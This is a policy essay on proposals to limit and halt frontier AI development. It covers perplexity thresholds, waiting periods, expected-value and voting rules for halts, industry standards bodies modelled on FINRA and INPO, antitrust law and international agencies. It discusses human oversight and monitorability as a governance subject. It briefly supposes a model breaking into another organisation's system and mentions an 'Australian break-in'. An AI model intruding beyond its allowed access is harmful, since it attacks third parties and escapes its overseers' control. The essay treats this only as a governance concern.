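On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common thresholds for all frontier developers, to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safeguards improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The test at the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can reliably follow what a model is doing, because OpenAI has found more capable models harder to monitor. The proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

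OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A language model works through a text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on up to q_N, then

perplexity = (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_N)^(−1/N)

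A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity is easy to calculate and does not depend on an expert's opinion. But Pachocki acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). One reason is that developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 1 in 2³⁰⁰. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a perplexity of 2³, or 8, while one that divides it into 150 has a perplexity of 2², or 4. A threshold of 5 would catch only the second model, even though both predict the passage equally well.

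Measuring the probability per character would solve that problem, but developers would still need a test text that none of their models had seen in training. Pachocki also accepts that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a company could make a system much more capable without changing its perplexity. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but it calculated the figures with internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. A joint oversight body would have to take the measurement itself, on text it kept secret.

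The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. Three years earlier, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific, calling for an international authority that could inspect systems and restrict their deployment. Altman and Brockman now accept that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", but they do not say who would make that judgment.

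### Amodei's blocking power and waiting period

Amodei had published his own proposals a few hours earlier, which gave government a clearer role. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began developing a new model or deployed one internally, and that a federal agency or an organisation it licensed would audit them. Auditors would also stage simulated cyberattacks to test whether attackers could steal the model weights.

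The most severe power would let the government block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety and security, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports that his waiting period would last 60 to 90 days, that an agency could extend it, and that it would cover only new models substantially more capable than earlier ones. People would have that time to study the model before it helped build its successor. The rule is attractive because an inspector can count days much more easily than measure danger. The agency would still have to decide which models were substantially more capable and which research counted as improving a successor. Anthropic's own 14-day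 rule exempts alignment, security and safety work, and the company decides what counts as such work.

Several critics think the wait is too short. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, said Amodei's policies would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would take AI to the level he fears. Over six generations, Anthropic's 14-day waits would add 84 days. Legally required waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, at least as long as the year that Larsen and Dean expected to gain from their cap on research compute. The legal version would matter far more than Anthropic's experiment if the agency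 could enforce it.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project criticize the blocking power. According to Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so companies would carry on with official approval. This objection is weaker against the waiting period, which applies even when nobody has found a danger, but it matters again when the agency has to decide whether to extend the wait.

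A dishonest risk assessment might be hard to detect. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement that would be hard for a determined company to game. He notes that Anthropic already keeps a framework for California law alongside its own safety policy.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. He also expects large companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. An agency that can stop a company can also use that power to favour its competitors. Written grounds and a right of appeal would limit that danger but not remove it.

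Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He said the only federal bill its lobbyists had supported was the draft it published in October, which would allow a halt only for an imminent catastrophe. Amodei has said he will make the new principles one of his top priorities. Until Anthropic supports a bill containing them, the October draft is better evidence than his statement of what the company will accept in law.

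Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. This would remove most of an agency's discretion, because it would no longer have to weigh each model's benefits against its risks, but someone would still have to decide which systems counted as superintelligent.

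### Decisions by officials

Officials can respond quickly to a danger that nobody thought to list as a trigger. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

A developer that does not know the grounds for an order cannot show that it has fixed the problem, and its competitors cannot tell what would lead to the same order against them. Officials should at least have to state the risk, the evidence they relied on, and what the developer must do to have the order lifted, even if part of that statement stays confidential.

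A standing commitment could use automatic triggers for orders that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, and leave more disruptive orders to officials. If a model broke into another organisation's system, for example, the developer would immediately have to suspend the model's internal use for 72 hours and open the logs. The oversight body would then have three days to decide whether to extend the suspension or halt training. If it did nothing, the suspension would end.

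### When a halt is worth its cost

The members need a way to compare the harm a halt might prevent with the harm it would do. Let *p* be the probability of serious harm if the developer continues, *L* the size of that harm, *e* the share of the expected harm that a halt would prevent, and *c* the harm the halt would do.

If the developer continues, the expected loss is p × L. If it halts, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − e) × L, but everyone together pays c. The halt is worth ordering when

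p × e × L > c

In a hypothetical case, the harm would cost $50 billion, and a halt of several weeks would cost $400 million and prevent 40 per cent of the expected loss. Then e × L is $20 billion, and the halt breaks even when p, the probability of the harm, is 2 per cent.

| Probability of harm | Expected loss prevented | Worth a $400 million halt? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $100 million | No |
| 2% | $400 million | Break-even |
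| 5% | $1 billion | Yes |
| 10% | $2 billion | Yes |

Usually nobody will know p. Suppose the body's experts think there is an 80 per cent chance that p is 0.5 per cent and a 20 per cent chance that it is 10 per cent. If the body acted only on the more likely figure, it would not order a halt. That would be a mistake, because the average of the two figures, weighted by their chances, is 2.4 per cent, which gives an expected saving of $480 million and a reason to halt.

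The same disagreement makes an investigation valuable. Halting at once gives an average net gain of $80 million. If investigators could first establish the true value of p, the body would halt only when it was 10 per cent. That would happen in a fifth of cases, with a net gain of $1.6 billion in each, so the average gain would be $320 million. The investigation is therefore worth up to the difference, $240 million, provided the harm cannot happen while it is under way.

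A milder order may be better still. Suppose that restricting internal use would cost $50 million and prevent 30 per cent of the expected loss. When p is 2.4 per cent, the restriction gives a net gain of $310 million, compared with $80 million for the full halt. The full halt is better only when p exceeds 7 per cent. In this example the body should restrict internal use, investigate, and halt training if the higher estimate proves right.

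The other three numbers are also uncertain. A halt at one company prevents little if a rival will finish a similar model within weeks, so *e* depends on how many developers have joined the body. Share prices are a poor guide to *c*. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day. If *L* includes human extinction, almost any probability will justify almost any halt, and the formula stops being useful. The body would need a separate limit for such risks.

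The developer will often get a different answer from the same formula. If it expected to pay only a tenth of the damage, perhaps because it would go bankrupt first, its own break-even probability would be 20 per cent. A careful and honest company could therefore refuse a halt that was clearly worthwhile for everyone else.

### How many members must agree

Even with good evidence, members of an oversight body will make mistakes. Suppose the body has five members, and each votes for a warranted halt with a probability of 0.8. If they decide independently, all five vote for it with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so a body that required unanimity would miss about two out of three warranted halts.

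| Votes required | Acts when a halt is warranted | Acts when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.001% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 99% | 8% |
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 41% |

The number of false alarms also depends on how often real dangers occur, so a simple majority, which looks by far the best rule, may not suit every intervention. If 20 of every 1,000 cases warrant a halt, a majority would order about 19 of those halts and about 8 unnecessary ones. If two votes were enough, the body would miss fewer than one of the 20 on average, but would order about 80 unnecessary halts. Two votes might be reasonable for a three-day suspension but far too few for withdrawing a model.

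The votes will not be independent, because members will read the same test results, consult many of the same experts and hear the same arguments from the developer. Suppose they vote as a bloc in half of all cases and independently in the other half. The majority rule would then catch 87 per cent of warranted halts, and its false-alarm rate would rise from 0.9 to 5.4 per cent, or about 53 unnecessary halts in the 1,000 cases. The body could make the votes more independent by commissioning two separate tests and having members write down their views before discussion.

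A developer should not vote on an intervention against itself. If it held one of the five seats and always voted no, the body would order 82 per cent of warranted halts under majority rule and none under a unanimity rule. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes, but not from votes on enforcement, where the permanent members keep their vetoes.

The developer's rivals should not vote either. Suppose two of the remaining members are competitors who always vote for a halt because they expect to gain customers. The body would then need only one of the two neutral members to agree, and would order 19 per cent of the unwarranted halts put before it. Competitors might also protect one another, since any of them could be the next to face a halt. The NTSB has a better arrangement, in which companies help establish the facts but its own board decides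 the cause. An AI body could hear the developer, use experts from rival companies, and leave the vote to people who work for none of them.

### Powers to stop in law

The European Commission has the clearest statutory power to order an intervention. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can have a model restricted or withdrawn, and it can demand further safeguards if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a risk across the EU. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. If a company disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion, probably more than a short withdrawal from one market would cost.

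The Commission can first open a "structured dialogue" in which the company offers to reduce the risk, and can then make that offer legally binding. This resembles a standing commitment enforced by a regulator, except that the company makes the offer after officials become concerned. The Act does not list halting a training run among the measures the Commission can demand.

In Britain, the House of Commons report *Guardrails for growth* recommended a "power to stop". A recommendation from MPs does not bind the government, and creating the power would still require a law.

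Australia's proposed regulator would enforce six duties, including security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reports. According to Piper Alderman's summary, none is a duty to stop when the regulator asks. A parliamentary committee recommended wider limits on how authorities may use voluntarily disclosed information against the company that disclosed it, and the government has agreed to explore such protections. Developers may likewise disclose less to any body that could use the information to halt their training.

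### Appeals, expiry and mistaken orders

Anthropic's draft bill requires a judge's approval before a halt. This protects the company from a bad order but leaves the model running while lawyers argue. Under EU law, by contrast, a company can challenge a Commission decision in court but must normally comply in the meantime unless the judges suspend the decision. The EU rule is better for a short halt, which costs money but is mostly reversible. A joint oversight body could promise an appeal within ten days to a panel whose members had no part in the original decision.

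Every halt should have an end date. The five powers' dispute in 1947 over when UN troops should go home showed how much depends on what happens if nobody can agree. A blocking minority can prolong a halt that lasts until the body lifts it, or end one that lapses unless the body renews it. A lapse is fairer to the developer, but very short orders would undermine warranted halts. If members voted independently each time, a warranted halt that needed four renewals by majority vote would survive all four only 79 per cent of the time. The clock should also stop whenever the developer is late in handing over evidence, so that the developer can't simply wait for the order to run out.

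Some orders will be mistaken despite these precautions, and a company that halted unnecessarily will want compensation. If the body had to pay the full $400 million from the earlier example, one mistake would use up two years of the $200 million annual budget imagined for a four-member body, and its members would soon become afraid to act.

European courts have made it hard for companies to win damages for mistaken regulatory decisions. In 2001 the Commission blocked a merger between two French makers of electrical equipment, Schneider and Legrand, and a court annulled its decision the following year. Schneider sought about €1.7 billion in damages, but in 2009 the EU's highest court let it recover only certain costs of taking part in the renewed procedure. An AI oversight body could be more generous without risking its existence if its members paid into a fund that compensated developers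 for mistaken halts up to a fixed limit. The people who gave the orders would be personally liable only for bad faith.

A joint body's approval should not protect a developer from claims for harm caused by its lack of reasonable care. If it did, the developer would have less reason to look for dangers that the body's tests had missed. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not give a company this protection either, and thezvi agrees. Developers would also need to change their contracts with customers, who might otherwise sue them for interrupting a service on the body's orders.

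## Oversight bodies run by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic based their planned oversight body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body through which an industry sets and enforces rules for its own members. American nuclear operators have a comparable organisation that inspects their plants but cannot fine them. Each draws much of its authority from a government agency that can step in when self-regulation fails. The AI companies also wanted a government agency behind their body, but are now going ahead without one.

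### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which he published on 14 July 2026 while running Google DeepMind. The body would have federal oversight, get most of its money from industry, and include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI on its board. It would test models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind in August and is now its chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

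At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Thirty days include about 21 working days, so evaluators would get the 20 working days that the AEF-1 standard often calls for only if the developer used the whole period.

Hassabis also wrote that the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers "if deemed necessary". He did not say who would decide whether a slowdown was necessary or what the companies would then have to do.

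The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the proposal, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Amodei preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with statutory power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted a voluntary start for pragmatic reasons but wanted a precise timetable for making the system mandatory.

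Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have held working-group meetings since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The White House meanwhile considered a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees FINRA. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). By then Altman had said that the leading developers must create a standards body even without government support.

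The companies' reported plan is much thinner than the proposal it grew out of.

| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The companies' reported plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Federal | None |
| Tests before release | The body runs them, with federal agencies where national security is involved | The body sets standards for them |
| Other tasks | Updating the tests, and dealing with serious flaws found after release | Standards for reporting incidents, and certification of outside auditors |
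| If a model fails | Eventually, no release in the US market | Not specified |
| Slowdown | The body could coordinate one | Not reported |

As of early December 2026, the authority does not seem to exist yet. A news aggregator reported in early October that it had launched, but established outlets have reported only a plan, with a tentative name and several well-known candidates for chief executive. The companies have published no charter that would show what members must promise.

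Much could still be added to that charter. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time. They would put several years of funding and access to models, including internal ones, into the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Such an agreement would be close to a standing commitment. They would also spend AI companies' money on shared testing tools rather than on the people who define what counts as safe. A developer could then pay much of the cost without gaining influence over the standard its models have to meet.

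### What FINRA's powers rest on

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation with more than 3,000 member firms. It writes rules, licenses brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and examines its members' books. Its rules require members and their employees to hand over records and give testimony on request, which amounts to a standing commitment to give FINRA access. It can fine, suspend or expel those who refuse.

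Congress first authorised organisations of this kind in 1938. For decades, a firm could choose direct supervision by the SEC instead of joining one. Congress removed that option in 1983, and nearly every firm that trades securities with the American public must now belong to FINRA.

Fines show most clearly why compulsory membership matters. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not sue to collect its disciplinary fines. Brokers who want to stay in business pay anyway, because FINRA can otherwise shut them out of the industry, but those who have already left often do not.

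| Feature of FINRA | Could AI developers create it by contract? | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Yes, for those willing to join | Firms cannot stay in the business without joining |
| Fees | Yes | Members cannot avoid them by leaving |
| Examinations | Yes | A refusal can end a broker's career |
| Fines | Yes | Brokers must pay to keep working |
| Expulsion | Yes, but the developer could keep training and selling models | The firm loses the right to trade with the public |
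| SEC supervision | No | A public agency approves rules and hears appeals |

SEC supervision also restrains FINRA. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm under a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business on its own authority. Congress would face the same constitutional problem if it let an AI standards body keep models off the market without review by a public agency.

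These powers have not made FINRA strict. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has complained that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them from time to time than to comply. Kahn also cites the consultancy SLCG, which found that FINRA did not apply a new "restricted" label for high-risk brokers to any firm in the label's first year, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. The consultancy works for lawyers who sue brokers, so it has an interest in finding offenders, but it is still surprising that FINRA labeled none.

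FINRA's board has more public members than industry members. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this majority may not be enough, because public members can develop their own conflicts of interest. The closest comparison they draw to AI companies paying their own evaluators is with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

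In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setters and auditors rather than a regulator under White House control. Concern about White House control is reasonable after the administration's order against Anthropic's models in June. However, SEC supervision would have been a middle course, since the agency works under a statute and courts can review its decisions. Without it, the Standards Authority can bind only companies that choose to join, and only while they stay.

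### Peer review in the nuclear industry

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. An INPO team visits each plant for a week or two about every two years. The team includes engineers and managers on loan from other plants, who watch the staff work and compare their methods with the best practice elsewhere.

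INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the rating from the public, but at an annual conference the chief executives learn how their plants compare. An executive whose plant does badly has to face colleagues who know that an accident there could hurt all of them. The best-known study of the institute is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees.

Plant owners face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They insure one another against property damage through a mutual company, which requires membership in INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law requires owners to carry such insurance and to share the cost of a very serious accident at any plant, up to about $158 million for each reactor they own.

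Plant performance has improved greatly since INPO was founded. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, but less than one a year by the early 2000s. INPO deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and competition in some electricity markets rewarded reliable plants. Since every plant joined INPO, researchers have no non-members to compare them with.

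After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. At first it had no outside inspectors or real penalties. In a 2000 study, the management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members. They found no sign that membership had sped up improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. INPO's inspections and ratings therefore seem to matter, although King and Lenox measured toxic emissions, not accidents.

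INPO has also struggled to influence a member until the regulator stepped in. It had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of the company's management and recovery plans, which helped to force out its two top executives soon afterwards.

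Reviewers can also miss a danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through most of the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Neither INPO's teams nor the NRC's inspectors had noticed the damage, which had developed over several years.

AI developers could copy the visits and the private ratings fairly easily, but they would have more trouble copying the conditions that surrounded them. In 1979 most American electricity companies had regional monopolies, so an engineer could help another plant without his own company losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and no law makes them pay for one another's accidents. They have no mutual insurer that could raise a developer's premiums after a bad rating, and the Standards Authority would have no regulator to close a laboratory that ignored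 its reviewers.

The oil industry has tried to copy INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar institute and advised keeping it separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby. In 2011, the companies set up their Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute. The founders of an AI authority will also be tempted to house it in a lobby group, since their policy staff already work together on proposed laws.

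### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the three sponsors of the Standards Authority plan signed an accord at the White House with Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, five days after the plan was reported. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. Under its four points, each company should monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to oversee those controls, have an independent outsider assess them, and report the results to a committee of its board.

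AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* found that the 308-word accord set no deadlines or penalties and named no auditors. The companies agreed to deadlines on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force, according to a White House account reported by CNA.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for internal controls |
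| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | To "aim" to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

The promise about the board committee is the weakest of these because it uses the word "aim". A company that misses any of the dates will face no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Still, the dates make the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask the six companies on 1 January who their auditors are.

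The accord gives a joint oversight body almost nothing directly. Each company chooses its own auditor and receives the findings through its own board. No shared body gets a copy, and none can ask for access, staff or a halt. The Standards Authority is supposed to certify auditors, but the companies must hire theirs by the end of December, probably before the Authority opens. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from an accreditation requirement, but the accord does not answer her question.

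The agreement could help a joint body indirectly. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. At one of these meetings, they could agree to send every auditor's report to the same office in the same format. This would require little of them and would give a joint body its first regular supply of evidence.

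### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers already have a shared organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in 2024. TechCentral reported in July 2026 that xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it.

The Frontier Model Forum describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit that identifies best practices, advances research, and helps companies and governments share information. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one member finds a flaw that probably affects the others' models, it has a legal and practical way to warn them.

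The Forum does not inspect its members, rate them or tell them to stop. Three of its four founders are now planning a separate body, which suggests that they don't see the Forum as the right place for standards and certification. They may be right, because members share information more freely with an organisation that cannot inspect or punish them. The Standards Authority could leave technical warnings to the Forum and concentrate on verification.

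### Competition law and joint slowdowns

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals may normally agree on how to test products or report accidents. An agreement to develop products more slowly is much riskier legally, because it limits what customers can buy. According to the Center for AI Safety, a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to lower the quality of their products and improve them more slowly.

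A good safety reason may not be enough to protect an agreement between competitors from US antitrust law. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that Congress had chosen competition and that the engineers could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. Developers who agree to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

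European competition law is no more lenient. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement. The Commission treated the restriction of technical development as a cartel in its own right, even though the carmakers had not fixed prices. An AI slowdown might protect the public, whereas the carmakers' agreement harmed it, but the AI companies would have to prove that difference after the fact.

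A developer might reduce the risk of breaking competition law by making its promise to an independent body instead of to its rivals. If the body sets a published safety test and each company separately agrees not to release a model that fails it, the arrangement looks more like an ordinary product standard. This is not a complete defence, because a court may treat identical promises as one agreement if each company signed expecting the others to. The body would also need fair procedures. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange had broken competition law by making its members cut their telephone lines to two outside brokers without giving the brokers reasons or a hearing.

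Amodei has said that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for safety discussions. The Center for AI Safety thinks the accord's promise of regular meetings could serve as one, and that this could be the accord's most important part. But the promise would be weak legal protection. The administration can decide not to prosecute the companies, but the next administration may take a different view, and neither can stop a customer or competitor from suing them for three times the damage.

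Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan under antitrust law. A favourable answer is useful, but private plaintiffs could still sue. Congress could give firmer protection by law. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, the government used the Defense Production Act to shield an agreement under which suppliers coordinated deliveries of medical equipment. The government approved the agreement beforehand and supervised the meetings. Similar terms would suit a temporary halt in training, provided they covered only the halt and did not let the companies discuss prices or customers.

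Federal oversight would also have helped protect the Standards Authority from competition law. American courts have generally shielded stock-market rules from that law where the SEC actively supervises them. A private authority that coordinated a slowdown in AI development would have no such protection, so its lawyers may advise it to leave that task out of its charter.

### Whether incumbents would write the rules for their rivals

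Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). He agrees that AI needs guardrails but questions "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". AI Central makes a similar case against the White House accord. It argues that the six signatories already have safety teams and outside evaluators, so if Congress turned the accord into law, they would comply on the first day while smaller companies would have to start from nothing. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also called the safety campaign a strategy for locking out competitors.

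In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. He also says that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government requires them and can impose fines. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a partial counterexample, since its reviewers have no such powers. However, the case of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant supports Karpf's argument, because managers there ignored INPO's reviewers until the regulator acted.

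Gomez has historical grounds for suspicion. In 1980 American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential fire-safety code. They raised safety concerns about plastic, some of which may have been sincere, but they also paid for about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting, where plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a steel company could be liable for the result.

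Hassabis replies that his rules would apply only to frontier models. Start-ups and universities with less capable systems would be exempt, and any organisation could earn the frontier label by building a model that met the threshold. He told Axios that companies might even want the label for its prestige. This answers the objection for most small companies, but not for the few that are catching up with the leaders. If testing and audits cost every frontier developer $20 million a year, a company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on them, while a company with $200 million would spend 10 per cent. The authority could charge fees in proportion to revenue or compute, or supply the tests free.

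It also matters which kind of rule the large developers support. Paperwork and certification burden newcomers most, while a waiting period before a company may use its most capable model for research holds back the leader most. If the large developers supported only the first kind, Gomez's charge would look strong. Their recent behaviour is mixed. Anthropic has accepted delays to its own models, but nothing in the accord would slow its signatories down.

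Nobody can recall published weights, so the authority has good reason to test open models more carefully before release. But a company that gives its model away has less income to pay for the tests. Hassabis proposed a few seats for open-source developers, which would at least let them object to a rule before it took effect.

For now, the authority could do only limited harm to its members' competitors, because joining is voluntary. Cohere can decline and keep selling its models, as can the Chinese developers whom Hassabis also wants to cover. That would change if large customers began to demand the authority's certificate, or if Congress made its tests compulsory. Members would have a strong reason to ask Congress to do so, since they would already be following rules that their rivals could ignore. Congress should therefore decide who votes on the standards before making them compulsory.

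## Proposals for an international AI agency

Membership of the planned Standards Authority is voluntary, so a frontier developer in another country could ignore it. Most proposals for an international agency would solve this by having states sign a treaty and impose its rules on the companies in their territory. Developers would then have no choice about joining, but the agency would have to go through governments for almost everything it needed from developers.

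### Chesterman's International Artificial Intelligence Agency

*Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) proposes an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the IAEA's bargain, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspection in return for help with nuclear power and medicine. Chesterman wants a similar exchange for AI, in which the leading states would share the technology's benefits and every member would accept limits on its dangerous uses. The leading states have a reason to agree, because they cannot expect to keep dangerous systems to themselves for long.

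Chesterman's main "red lines" concern weapons that lack meaningful human control and AI systems that might become impossible to control or contain. States would also have to stop anyone from deploying a system that investigators could not trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. In 2021, he saw no immediate danger of an uncontrollable general AI. He expected states to begin by agreeing on the principle of human control, and to review periodically whether they also needed to limit research.

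The agency would set safety standards, collect information about rogue systems and coordinate the response to emergencies. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which the Soviet Union at first tried to conceal, states agreed to notify the IAEA or the countries at risk of any accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. Chesterman thinks states would adopt a similar duty for AI soon after the first real emergency, if not before. However, the duty would fall on states, which can report only what they know about. After the Australian break-in of June 2026, for example, the US government could have warned Australia only if OpenAI had first told the US government.

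A member that crossed a red line would first face the agency's board, a small group of member states. The agency could not enforce its rules itself, so a serious case would go to the UN Security Council. The United States and China both have a veto there and could block any penalty against themselves.

### Certified countries and controlled chips

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a different sanction, trade restrictions, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or models, by checking whether a country's laws met a minimum standard and whether its regulators enforced them. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries the chips needed to develop AI.

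Civil aviation already works in a similar way. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator found that its Mexican counterpart did not meet international safety standards, and barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. The restriction lasted until September 2023. It gave the airlines a good reason to want a better regulator at home, even if they had done nothing wrong. But aircraft landings are easy to observe, while customs officers would have trouble telling whether a foreign company had designed its products with an uncertified AI model.

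Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies only on access to advanced chips to get countries to comply. Each government would first require its frontier developers to give notice of large training runs, protect their model weights, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Regulators might later have to approve training runs before they began. An International AI Agency, which would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, would monitor these national systems. Under a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose systems the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

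A company that refused to cooperate could not assemble enough chips for its next model, and if a country refused, the same would be true of all its developers. This is a stronger penalty than the Security Council is likely to impose, and members could apply it without a vote. But it would work slowly against anyone who already has a large stock of chips, and it would hardly work against the United States, whose companies design most of them.

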